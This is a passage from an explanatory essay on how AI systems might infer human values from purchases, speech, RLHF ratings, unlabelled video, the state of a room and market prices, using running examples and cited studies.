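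Another advantage of purchases is that misrepresenting what you want costs money. But people buy exercise bikes they never ride, and Ana's weekly shop may partly reflect the diet she hopes to keep. If she throws out half the fruit on Friday, her basket overstates how much she wants to eat it, and an assistant that had seen only her receipts would order the same amount again.

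## What do people's words and ratings reveal?

When Ana tells her doctor that she wants less sugar, an observer can treat the remark as behaviour, like a purchase, and ask why she made it. She may have wanted help, or she may have wanted the doctor to think well of her. The observer can also treat the remark as a report about Ana and her other behaviour and ask whether it is true, which they could not ask about her reaching for a chocolate.

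People can also describe situations that an observer would otherwise have to wait to see. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of mushroom foraging, where an expert can warn a beginner about a poisonous kind before either has come across one.

### Two readings of "Less chocolate"

Suppose Ana tells the assistant who fills her bowl, "Less chocolate." Taken literally, this rules out leaving the amount as it is, but she could want either a little chocolate or none. If the assistant thought these two equally likely before she spoke, they are still equally likely.

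But Ana could have said "No chocolate", and the assistant can learn something from the fact that she didn't. The rational speech act model, which comes from cognitive science, turns this thought into a calculation. It starts with an imaginary literal listener, who assigns a probability L(w | u) to each wish *w* after hearing the utterance *u*. The speaker then chooses among utterances by the Boltzmann formula, favouring those that would lead the literal listener to the right wish:

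P(u | w) ∝ exp(β ln L(w | u)) = L(w | u)^β

Finally, the real listener uses Bayes' rule to work back from what the speaker said to what she wants.

If Ana wants a little chocolate, only "Less chocolate" fits, so she always says it. If she wants none, "Less chocolate" has a weight of 1/2 and "No chocolate" has a weight of 1, so with β at 1 she says "Less chocolate" a third of the time. When the assistant hears "Less chocolate", it should therefore favour "a little" over "none" by 3 to 1, which is a probability of 75 per cent. With β at 3, the probability rises to 90 per cent.

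As with pushes and purchases, the result depends on the list of options. If Ana had only a "more" button and a "less" button, the probability would stay at 50 per cent. It should also stay at 50 if she avoids saying "No chocolate" because it would sound ungrateful, but an assistant that ignored politeness would still raise it to 75.

### Instructions and descriptions

Sumers and colleagues adapted this model to a speaker who wants the listener to do well, rather than just to be well informed. Their speaker can give an instruction, such as "pick the spotted red mushroom", or a description, such as "blue mushrooms are worth 2 less". An instruction is ideal for the patch in front of the listener but no help in a patch without that mushroom. The speaker weighs the two according to H, the number of patches the listener will visit:

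U = (1/H) × reward in this patch + (1 − 1/H) × average reward in other patches

In simulations, instructions worked better when H was 1, and descriptions worked better when the listener had further to go alone.

The researchers then asked people to advise imaginary tourists by choosing utterances from drop-down menus. The 99 people who passed the checks produced 2,772 utterances, mostly instructions for tourists visiting one patch and descriptions for those visiting more. A program that interpreted these utterances literally earned an average of 0.79 per mushroom, out of a best possible average of 1.75. Programs that assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91, and one that inferred both the speaker's rewards and how far ahead the speaker was thinking earned 0.94. This last program did slightly better than one given the real number of patches, probably because people didn't plan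 exactly as the theory assumed.

People also departed from the theory by telling the truth. A speaker who cared only about the tourists' rewards would sometimes exaggerate, for example by saying that spots add 2 when they add 1, but participants regularly chose the accurate description. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to learn from what people say, but the researchers had taught participants what each mushroom was worth. The experiment therefore tested how well people pass on values they have just learned, not how well they know their own.

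### Is language necessary?

LaCroix (2024) argues in *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* that robust value alignment is impossible without linguistic communication. He treats alignment as a principal–agent problem, in which a principal delegates a task to an agent. In a standard economic model, a principal who knows everything the agent knows can write a contract that makes the agent do what the principal wants, even if their aims conflict. But two parties with the same aim can still fail if one lacks information, as when both win a prize only if one guesses the number the other has chosen. He concludes that alignment is mainly a problem of passing on information, and that complex cases need language because speakers can combine words to be as specific as they like.

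He considers whether inverse reinforcement learning is an exception, but argues that behaviour is too ambiguous and that asking people what they want is much faster than watching them.

One objection is that people who share a language often fail to align their values. LaCroix replies that he claims only that language is necessary, not sufficient. But people can convey some fairly complicated wishes by demonstrating, correcting and comparing, so his argument seems to show that language is very useful rather than necessary. He offers this weaker claim as a fallback. Language also doesn't remove the kind of ignorance his economic model describes. A job applicant may speak perfectly well and still overstate their skills, which is one reason employers don't rely on applicants' word.

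### Saying and paying

Economists have measured one kind of overstatement by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they actually pay. They call the gap hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (James Murphy and colleagues, 2005) covers 83 comparisons from 28 studies. In the median comparison, the stated value was 1.35 times the actual value. The mean ratio was 2.6, because a few comparisons had very large gaps.

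Jonas Schmidt and Tammo Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, collected 115 comparisons from 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 per cent on average. Their analysis covers only consumer goods, whereas the older one included public goods, for which it found weak evidence of a larger bias. The difference between the two results therefore doesn't show that people have become more accurate.

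Dividing every stated value by 1.21 would not correct them all equally well, because Schmidt and Bijmolt found that the bias was greater for expensive products and speciality goods. The two analyses also differ on which kinds of question produce less bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people made choices than when they named a figure. Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias in methods that infer a price from how people judge imaginary offers than in direct questions about price. If people overstated everything by the same proportion, their answers would still rank things correctly, so stated values are probably a better guide to which things someone prefers than to how much they would give up for them.

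### A click between two answers

The ratings used to train language models fall between talk and choice. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater reads a prompt and two answers and clicks on the better one, and a program fits a reward function to the clicks. The click is an action, and its grounding is the rule that clicking on an answer means preferring it. But raters are doing a job and may have no use for either answer.

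*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the usual assumption that raters prefer one answer to the other with a fixed probability, so disagreement between them is just noise. The datasets typically contain only the prompt, the answers and the click, so an analyst can't tell whether a rater was in a hurry. If unhurried raters favour an accurate answer and hurried ones favour a longer, inaccurate one, their clicks can cancel out when pooled, as Ana's choices at her desk and in the shop did.

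Instructions also make it harder to infer values from ratings. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite studies in which raters sometimes overrode their own judgement because they thought a machine would learn from their ratings, and others in which raters interpreted the same principles differently. They suggest treating ratings as survey answers rather than as observations of a stable preference. When a rater follows a guideline they disagree with, like Anscombe's man who pumps for his wages, their rating is better evidence of what the guideline requires than of what they value.

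### Outcomes or decisions

Raters also differ in what they judge. Imagine one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't yet hit, and another of a car that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first car has suffered less damage so far, but most people would probably say that the second was better driven. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two accounts of such judgements. On the usual account, raters go by the sum of the rewards within each clip, called its partial return. On the alternative, they go by regret, which measures how far each step falls short of the best one available:

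regret = Σ [V(s) − Q(s, a)], summing over the steps in the clip

V(s) is the total reward the agent can expect from state *s* if it acts as well as possible, and Q(s, a) is the total if it takes action *a* first.

For example, suppose a delivery van loses 1 for every step until it arrives. One clip shows two steps towards the destination and another shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so a rater who judges outcomes is indifferent. But each step away wastes two moves, one out and one back, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has none. With β at 1, a rater who judges decisions picks the first clip 98 per cent of the time. A program that models this rater as judging outcomes will infer that the two steps towards the destination earned 4 more than the two steps away, although the van lost 1 on every step.

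A program can also go wrong when raters do judge outcomes. Adding 2 to the reward for every step wouldn't change their choices between clips of equal length, but the van would then gain 1 per step and collect the most reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the best policies, whereas comparisons based on partial return may not.

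They tested both accounts on 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had learned the rules of a delivery game. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.69, partial return scored 0.62 and regret 0.57. Regret also led to near-optimal driving more often when there were few preferences, though both accounts did well with enough of them. The regret account depends on raters recognising a good decision, which is harder outside their expertise. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that it also makes little difference to most current training of language models, because each answer counts as a single step. It should matter more for ratings of long conversations or tasks.

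### Changing the raters

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change people's choices to fit a chosen account, rather than look for the account that fits people best. Using the same kind of game, they showed some raters the partial return or regret of each clip, and trained others to calculate it. Both methods shifted people's choices significantly towards the intended account. When people trained on one game were tested on another, only the training in partial return carried over, perhaps because calculating regret had tired people out.

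Rewording the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved people significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making didn't move them significantly towards regret, though people tended to judge by regret anyway. In a version of the game with random tunnels, a question meant to draw attention to where the van ended up made people judge by the quality of its decisions instead. Except for the test that showed people the figures, these experiments had only 9 or 10 people per group.

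A better fit did not always produce a better reward function. People trained to judge by partial return followed that account closely, but the program learned less from their choices than from those of untrained people. The researchers attribute this result to gaps in what partial return can reveal.

They describe their methods as changing how people express a reward function without changing the function itself. This is plausible in a game where everyone has learned the same scores. Ratings of real answers have no agreed score to check against, and training someone to judge in a particular way might change what they want as well as how they rate.

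### What the rater thought happened

A rater may also be mistaken about what they are rating. In one early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked as if it had grasped it, and the robot got credit for the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose giving the credit to whatever the rater believed had happened. In their model, the rater's score for a video is

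score = Σ (how strongly the rater believes a feature is present × the value of that feature)

If a rater scores the video 1 because they are sure the hand grasped the ball, they value grasping at 1 and hovering in front of the ball at 0. But if they always believe that a grasped ball has also been lifted, their scores reveal only the combined value of grasping and lifting. Lang and Forré prove that this ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs vary enough between videos to cover every combination of features that can occur.

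An observer needs to know what people believe before working out what they want, as with the spacecraft players who misjudged their controls. Lang and Forré suggest using large AI models to approximate raters' beliefs, but their paper is theoretical. A wrong guess about those beliefs could teach the program the wrong lesson, for example if the rater saw that the hand had missed and was rewarding it for getting close.

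### When words and deeds conflict

Combining several kinds of evidence might make up for the weaknesses of each. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six types of feedback in ten simulated environments: ratings out of ten, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and comparisons between descriptions. The two types that used descriptions generally worked best, though demonstrations worked best in a swimming task. Averaging the reward functions learned from all six types matched the best single type in one environment but did no better than the average type in another.

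A program generated all this feedback from a known reward function. Its descriptions were average rewards for groups of similar situations, which are far more precise than anything Ana could tell an assistant. The six types of feedback could disagree because of errors, but not because someone said one thing and wanted another.

In 2018, Shah knew of no work on resolving conflicts between speech and action. That year, *Future directions for ambitious value learning* pointed to one proposal with rules for combining different types of preference, but nobody had tried it on real problems. Most related work deals with unclear rather than contradictory evidence. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) describes a 2014 framework in which a machine uses the agreement between different sources to work out what a teacher's signals mean. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses language to narrow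 down what matters in a demonstration, and demonstrations to clarify vague instructions such as "Stay away". It needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than earlier methods that use language. Neither approach settles what to do when Ana's words and actions are both clear but contradict each other.

The simplest rule is to multiply the probabilities, as in ordinary Bayesian inference. Suppose the probability that Ana tells her doctor she wants less sugar is 0.8 if she prefers fruit and 0.2 if she prefers chocolate. Her remark then favours fruit by 4 to 1, and ten picks at her desk favour chocolate by 4,096 to 1. Together they favour chocolate by 1,024 to 1. Her statement about how she wants to eat from now on therefore counts as much as one pick from the bowl. The designer could give words more weight, but would need a reason for choosing how much.

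Shah later worked on this problem with Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and Herke van Hoof. In *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021), they point out that when two sources conflict, the model used to interpret at least one of them is probably wrong, so multiplying their likelihoods can produce misplaced confidence. Their method responds by considering a wider range of reward functions. In a toy environment, it struck a good balance between caution and using the evidence, but it doesn't determine which source is right.

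An assistant that took this approach might keep both chocolate and fruit in the bowl for now, tell Ana that she has been taking chocolate 8 times in 10, and ask whether she still wants less of it. Her answer would be one more utterance, and she might still say what she thinks she ought to, but she would know what she had been eating when she answered.

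## Can values be inferred when the action itself was not recorded?

The cases so far have all included some record of what the person did, such as a push, a purchase or a remark. Much of the evidence of how people live has no such record. A film shows everything in front of the camera but, as Steinhardt and Evans point out, does not separate a person's actions from the state of the world around them. A room shows only how its occupants left it. An observer can try to infer the missing actions and then the values behind them, but mistakes about what someone did will lead to mistakes about what they wanted.

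### Labelling a film from a few examples

An inverse dynamics model is a program that takes two successive video frames and estimates which action led from the first to the second. Researchers record the actions behind a small part of their video, train the model on that part and use it to label the rest. *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) calls this one of the simplest and most successful ways to learn from video on a large scale, and cites its success with the computer game Minecraft. The model generalises poorly when the unlabelled video contains actions or surroundings that are missing from the labelled part. Most existing film of people has no labelled part unless somebody watches it and decides by eye what counts as an action.

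### Learning a code for whatever changed

A latent action model postpones the need for labels. *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) describes a method that trains two programs together. The inverse model, I, receives the frames before and after a change, o and o′, and condenses the difference into a short code, z. The forward model, F, receives o and z, but not o′, and has to predict o′. Training adjusts both programs to reduce the average squared error of the prediction:

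error = ‖o′ − F(o, z)‖², where z = I(o, o′)

The code has to be small, because otherwise program I could pass the whole of o′ to program F, leaving F nothing to work out. The paper therefore allows only a limited number of distinct codes, so the programs must reuse each one in many situations. It hypothesises that heavy compression will make the codes correspond closely to the real actions. Usually, another program then learns to imitate the codes, and a few labelled recordings are enough to translate them into commands for a robot or game character.

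This can work when only one thing in the picture moves. But suppose a camera films Ana's desk while colleagues walk past behind her. Her reaches account for a variance of 1 in the picture and the colleagues' movements for a variance of 4, the two are unrelated, and the code can hold only one number. Tracking her reaches would leave an error of 4 and tracking the colleagues an error of 1, so training will make the code track the colleagues. *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?* (Zhang, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) analyses a simplified linear model and connects this kind of learning to principal component analysis, which summarises data by the directions in which they vary most.

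A larger code could hold both movements, but it would mix them together. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) proves for the linear case that if the background varies enough, the code that predicts best always contains information about the next frame's background. The forward model receives only the current frame, so information about anything new in the background can reach it only through the code.

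They also tested an existing model on videos of a robot arm, using copies of the videos in which a different, simulated robot made the same movements. They gave the inverse model a frame of the original robot followed by a frame of the substitute. The forward model then produced an image that looked like the substitute. If the code had held only the movement, the image would have shown the original robot in its new position. On a standard measure of image accuracy, the result was 7.3 decibels worse than normal when compared with the original robot, but only 1.9 decibels worse when compared with the substitute.

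Nikulin and colleagues measured how much a busy background interferes with inferring unrecorded actions. They collected 5,000 recordings for each of four simulated bodies, including a running cheetah and a walking humanoid, all controlled by trained programs. They put moving videos behind the bodies, shook the camera and changed the bodies' colours. They knew every true action but revealed the actions for at most 128 recordings per task, about 2.5 per cent.

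With these distractions, the original method did worse than a program that copied the labelled recordings. A redesigned version produced codes from which a simple formula could recover the true actions eight times more accurately. It also as much as doubled the final performance, but was still only slightly better than the copying program. Part of the improvement in the codes came from enlarging them from 128 numbers to 8,192. A program that can't tell actions from background does best by describing everything, so its code contains the true actions along with much else.

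Performance improved most when the programs used the labelled recordings while learning the codes, rather than only afterwards to translate them. This improved performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44 per cent of what a program achieved with every action labelled. But when the unlabelled video showed only the other three bodies, the method did no better than copying the labelled recordings. This result is discouraging for attempts to combine films of people with labels from robots.

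These programs all learn to imitate, and none infers a reward. But if an observer fed their codes into IRL as actions, the confusion would also affect the inferred values. Suppose a colleague passes Ana's desk every morning just as she takes her chocolate. If the code tracks the colleague, IRL will search for a reward function under which Ana wants colleagues to walk past.

### Showing the program where to look

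More recent methods try to replace the missing labels with other hints about what matters. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Unlock Task-Centric Latent Actions*, first looked for the cause of the problem. They rendered each frame of a simulated robot's work twice, with and without a distracting background. The programs saw the frames with the background but had to predict the next frame without it. This change alone made the codes and the robot's success rate as good as they were on clean video, so the problem came from making the forward model predict the background.

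Real footage has no matching copy with the distractions removed, so the researchers used a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. They had the forward model predict the vision-language model's internal summary of the next frame instead of the pixels. They got the best results by prompting the vision-language model to ignore the background and focus on the robot arm and the object of the task. Success rates rose by up to six times, though they depended heavily on which vision-language model was used, and some newer ones did worse than older ones.

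Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, draw a box around the agent in the first frame of a video. A segmentation program then follows the agent through the rest, and training counts only prediction errors on the agent's pixels. On four tasks with distractions, this raised the average score from 8 to 36 per cent of an expert's, compared with 57 per cent for a method that learned its codes with the help of true action labels.

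Somebody has to write the prompt or draw the box, and if they draw it around the colleague instead of Ana, the same film becomes a record of the colleague's actions. Fechner and colleagues gave their programs the whole picture, because a cup or tool in the agent's hand affects what the agent can do, and nobody could list all such objects in advance. In training, though, they count only errors inside the agent's outline. A code learned from Ana's outline would therefore describe how her hand moved, and would reflect what she picked up only so far as that changed the movement.

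In ordinary video, it may not be clear who the agent is. In *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a large collection of online video that includes dancers, guitarists' fingers and cars driving into view. Their codes could capture a man entering a room, and the researchers could transfer a person's entrance from one video to another. The man's entrance is his own action, but to whoever holds the camera it is an event in the surroundings. Even so, with a small added program that translated known commands into codes, the model planned robot movements nearly as well as models trained on labelled data from the same tasks. A code can therefore be useful for prediction and control without isolating anyone's actions.

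The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) treats accurate reconstruction as weak evidence that a code captures what the agent controls. In its example, a gripper pushes a block while the camera pans and a windmill turns. The survey recommends checking whether the code predicts the effects the agent can control and stays the same when the camera or background changes.

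A code that passed both checks would still not distinguish what a person does on purpose from what they do unintentionally. In the robot simulations, the true actions were known because a program issued every command. With film of people, even a perfect latent action model could give the pilot's reflex blow the same code as a deliberate punch, and the hunger striker the same code as the colleague who forgot lunch.

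### What an unbroken vase reveals

An observer who did not see people act may still learn something about their values from what they left behind. AIhub's *learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) describes a visitor who comes across an elaborate house of cards. Although nobody has mentioned it, the visitor takes care not to knock it down, because someone must have built it and probably wouldn't have made the effort without caring about it.

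In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turn this reasoning into a method. In their main example, Alice tells a household robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in its path. She has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, so the robot infers that she has been avoiding it.

Let sₙ be the state the robot finds. The robot doesn't know which actions produced it, so it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have:

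P(sₙ | R) = Σ P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁, R) × T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × … × π(aₙ₋₁ | sₙ₋₁, R) × T(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁)

The sum runs over every starting state and every sequence of actions and states that ends in the observed state sₙ. Each term is the probability of one complete history if Alice has reward function R and chooses her actions according to the Boltzmann formula. The method is to find the reward function that makes sₙ most probable.

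Suppose Alice crosses the room once a day by one of ten routes, one of which goes through the vase and breaks it. If she doesn't care about the vase, she takes each route equally often, so 81 of the 100 possible two-day histories leave it whole. If she does care, she takes the bad route once in 100 crossings, so the vase survives two days with probability 0.98. Each day the vase survives multiplies the odds that she cares by 0.99/0.9, or 1.1. If the odds start at 1 to 1, they rise to 2.6 to 1 after 10 days and about 13,800 to 1 after 100. If the vase stands in a corner that none of her routes crosses, it survives whether or not she cares, and the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long she has lived there.

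Shah and colleagues tested the method in small simulated worlds, where the robot knew how everything worked and which features might matter. The robot spared the vase on its way to the door. It also avoided stepping on a toy train that ran around a track, and correctly put no value on the train's position. Another robot, designed to keep everything as it was, broke the train immediately because breaking it kept it in the same place. In another world, the first robot received no instructions, saw two apples in a basket near some trees, and started picking apples.

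The method failed for one vase, which stood on the robot's route but far from Alice's. When the robot knew where Alice had started, it inferred almost nothing about the vase and walked through it. When it didn't know where she had started, it considered histories in which she would have passed the vase, and so avoided it. The robot behaved better with less information, but only because it treated Alice as having avoided a vase that she had never come near.

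The inference also depends on how long a history the robot assumes. If the robot assumes that Alice has been in the room longer than she has, it becomes more confident that she was protecting the vase. But two apples in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cared about apples, since she could have picked many more. If the robot assumes too short a history, it learns little about either. The method therefore seems safer for inferring what a robot should leave alone than for giving it new tasks. Shah and colleagues doubt that a robot should carry out a task it has inferred instead of the one it was given.

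### Running time backwards

Adding up every possible history is feasible in a small grid but not for a body with many moving joints. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample histories instead. Their program learns to predict which state and action probably came just before any given state. It works backwards for several steps, then simulates forwards from there using its current estimate of the reward function. If a vase is whole now but the current estimate is that Alice wants to break vases, the reconstructed past contains a whole vase, while the forward simulation breaks it. The program then lowers the reward for broken vases and repeats the process until the reconstruction and the simulation agree.

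The researchers took single snapshots of simulated bodies that other programs had trained to perform a task. From one snapshot of a running cheetah, their program learned to run forwards with a score of 4,591, compared with 13,236 for the original. With ten snapshots it scored 6,917. A much cruder rule, which rewarded any state resembling the snapshot, scored 6,466 from one snapshot and did far better than the full method at running backwards. The crude rule failed to reproduce a cheetah balancing on its front leg. The full method learned this fairly well from a single snapshot, though the cheetah sometimes fell over.

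These snapshots were unusually informative because they included the speed of every joint. They also came from programs that were pursuing a goal, with no other agents in the simulation. The results are good evidence that a state can preserve traces of the actions behind it, but the experiments relied on the assumption that the state reflected what somebody wanted.

### From outcomes to values

A state can sometimes be as informative as a full record. Suppose that on Friday eight chocolates and two pieces of fruit are missing from Ana's bowl, and an observer knows that she took them one at a time and that neither kind ran out. She could have taken them in any of 45 orders. Each order is equally probable under a given reward function, so the factor of 45 cancels when the observer compares two reward functions. The state of the bowl favours chocolate over fruit by 4,096 to 1, just as the record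 of her ten picks did.

But if colleagues took six of the chocolates, Ana took two of each, and the bowl is no evidence that she prefers either. An observer who sees only the result also doesn't see the circumstances of the action, such as Ana being on the phone, which was the main reason to doubt that her reaches expressed her values.

People often leave behind results they never wanted. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it, so the mess doesn't show how tidy he would like it to be. Summing over possible histories can account for this if the designer has included the right alternatives. For example, a liking for coffee easily explains coffee rings on a desk, but if the reward function includes rings and not coffee, the observer will conclude that the owner likes rings. Even if the model includes both, the observed state may not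 be enough to distinguish them. In one of Shah and colleagues' environments, Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot inferred both that she wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries. The mistake about batteries was harmless there, but it could lead a robot to throw away spare ones.

In other cases, the person could not have prevented the result. A tenant whose lease forbids painting may live with brown walls for ten years. An observer who assumes she could have repainted them will take each year as further evidence that she likes brown. This is the same error as assuming that a shopper could have chosen a packet she never noticed, except that here a longer history makes the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

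Some features of the world don't result from human action. A cobweb is as intricate as a house of cards, and an observer can dismiss it as evidence of human values only by knowing that spiders make cobwebs. Shah and colleagues accept that, without knowledge of how the world works, it is hard to tell whether people produced a feature. Their method can also miss things people value. People value the oxygen in the air, but the method would not infer that they want it, because human action isn't the reason it is there.

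Both methods also assume that one person produced the state, as Lindner and colleagues acknowledge. In most real places, many people act at once and limit what the others can do. If twenty people each leave one mug in an office sink, an observer who assumes a single occupant will infer a preference for full sinks that none of them has. It is even harder to infer values from a price that millions of buyers and sellers produce together.

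## What do market prices reveal about values?

A shop sells chocolate bars for $2, and Ana buys one. Her purchase is evidence that the bar was worth at least $2 to her. An observer can learn almost nothing about her from the price alone, because it would still have been $2 if she had stayed at home. Huge numbers of buyers and sellers produced that price together, within rules about who may sell what to whom. To treat a price as an action, an observer needs to know what it measures and whose action it is.

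### Five doses and ten buyers

Suppose a clinic has five doses of a medicine and ten people each want one. The most they would pay is $100, $90, $80 and so on down to $10. If the clinic charges everyone the same and sells exactly five doses, the price has to be between $50 and $60. Above $60 the fifth buyer drops out, and below $50 the sixth wants a dose too. The price therefore measures willingness to pay at the margin, meaning what a dose is worth to the people who only just get one or only just miss out.

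The other eight valuations can change without moving the price, as long as each stays on the same side of it. If the keenest buyer would die without the medicine and would pay $10,000 for it, the price is still between $50 and $60. The total the five buyers would have been willing to pay rises from $400 to $10,300, but the clinic still takes in about $275. Someone who sees only the price learns that five people valued a dose at least that much and five valued it no more than that.

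The rules of the sale also affect the price. If the clinic holds back two doses, the price rises to between $70 and $80, although nobody wants the medicine more than before. If the law caps the price at $20, nine people will want a dose at that price, and the clinic will have to choose among them in some other way.

Willingness to pay also depends on what people can afford. Suppose the buyer who would pay $60 earns $10,000 a month and has a mild headache, while the one who would pay $40 earns $1,000 a month and is seriously ill. The richer buyer gets the dose by offering 0.6 per cent of a month's income, although the poorer one offered 4 per cent. If losing a given share of income is equally bad for everyone, the poorer buyer was willing to make a sacrifice nearly seven times as large. Nothing in the sale supports that normative assumption, but an observer who simply adds up dollars is also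 assuming that a dollar matters equally to everyone.

### Putting a price on a small risk

Economists also use prices to value things that nobody sells directly. The best-known case is the value of a statistical life, which they usually work out from the extra pay that people get for dangerous jobs. *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, quotes a newspaper's illustration. If lumberjacks earn an extra $1,000 a year for work that kills one in 1,000 of them, then

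value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk of death = $1,000 ÷ 0.001 = $1 million

A thousand lumberjacks together receive $1 million for a risk that will kill one of them on average. That sum reflects the rate at which they exchange small risks for money, not what any of them would accept in return for certain death.

Real estimates come from statistical comparisons of many workers. Kniesner and Viscusi (2022), in *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks*, describe the usual method, which relates the logarithm of each worker's wage to the death rate in their job, while allowing for other characteristics. In American private industry in 2019, about 4 in every 100,000 full-time workers died on the job. The rate ranged from 0.3 in finance and insurance to 23 in farming, forestry, fishing and hunting. Suppose the comparison shows that someone on $60,000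 a year earns 0.2 per cent more for each additional death per 100,000 workers. That is $120 a year for a risk of 1 in 100,000, which gives a value of $12 million. The estimate depends on separating that $120 from differences in pay that have other causes.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives a figure of $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department adopted its method in 2013 and has since adjusted the figure only for inflation and rising incomes, so the increase isn't new evidence about how people feel about risk. Officials use such figures to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. However, WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency no longer puts a dollar value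 on the harm to health from fine particles and ozone.

The estimates behind these figures vary widely. Kniesner and Viscusi tabulate 1,025 estimates from 68 articles, with a median of $9.7 million in 2015 dollars. One in twenty was below −$1.7 million, which would mean that more dangerous jobs paid less, and one in twenty was above $35.7 million. American studies that used a detailed census of deaths at work agree more closely, with half of their estimates between $7.2 million and $16.8 million. The estimates researchers single out as their best are closer together still, but partly because researchers are less likely to single out a result that looks out of line with earlier ones.

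Critics doubt that the extra pay exists. Gelman, persuaded by the economist Peter Dorman, denies there is evidence that workers demand higher wages for riskier jobs. Readers of his post pointed him to newer studies that do find a premium, including one of fishing crews in Alaska. Another reader objected that the fishing study did not properly separate the danger of working in bad weather from its unpleasantness. *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (Lavetti 2023) reaches a less sweeping conclusion. Early studies compared different workers at one moment and could not account for each worker's skill, which matters because a skilled worker can often find a job that is both safer and better paid. Following the same workers over time reduced this problem but revealed others, since people don't change jobs at random and often can't move to the job they would prefer.

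In *The Effect of Local Area Unemployment on Compensating Wage Differentials*, Bender and Mridha examine one of the obstacles to moving. The standard theory assumes that a worker can always find a job without the hazard. This is false where unemployment is high, and they find that the measured premium for risk of injury can be much too low as a result. A roofer whose only alternative is unemployment will accept danger for very little extra pay, and an observer who assumes he turned down safe work will conclude that he hardly minds being hurt. An observer makes the same mistake about the peanut shopper by assuming that he rejected a packet he never noticed.

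Workers may also misjudge the risks. Kniesner and Viscusi reply that workers' beliefs follow the measured risks fairly closely, and that the theory can hold even if some workers don't understand the danger, because the wage depends mostly on the marginal worker. That is a reasonable defence of the wage as a price, but it makes the result harder to apply to anyone else, because employers fill dangerous jobs with the people who mind danger least or need the money most. Some of the studies that Kniesner and Viscusi review imply that an American with half the income would accept a given risk for roughly a third less. Using one figure for everybody may be fair, but wages can't justify it because it is a decision about how to treat people.

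### Random shoppers

Prices depend on demand, and demand usually falls when a price rises. The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that this can happen even when buyers aren't weighing costs against benefits. He considered people who buy from habit and ignore price changes as far as they can, and people who choose at random from whatever they can afford. In both cases, as Peck (2004) explains, total demand still falls when the price rises.

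Suppose each of a thousand shoppers has $12 to spend on fruit and chocolate, and picks any affordable way of spending all of it with equal probability. Krstic and Krstic note in *Rational Choice Theory And Random Behaviour* that such shoppers will on average land at the midpoint of the budget line, which here means spending $6 on each. If fruit costs $2, they buy 3 pieces on average. If the price rises to $3, they buy 2, only because they can afford less.

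A single shopper maximising ln(fruit) + ln(chocolate) would produce exactly these averages. An observer who fitted a reward function to the totals would infer a sensible person who cares equally about both foods, although nobody in the crowd cares about either. According to Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, the average choices between two goods even satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, which Ana breaks every week. In the Boltzmann formula, every shopper has a β of zero, so their behaviour carries no information about rewards.

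Becker concluded, in a passage quoted by Fresh Economic Thinking, that demand falling as prices rise supports the theory that households are irrational just as well as the theory that they are rational. This weakens a common defence of economic models, that people need not maximise anything so long as the market looks as if they do. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as a rival hypothesis, and concludes that the defence is weak. Records of individual shoppers would help tell the two theories apart, because a random shopper might buy six pieces of fruit one week and none the next, which market totals conceal.

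Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so his model doesn't explain where the prices come from. According to Econlib, Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that a market can reach equilibrium only if somebody in it is acting with a purpose.

### Random traders

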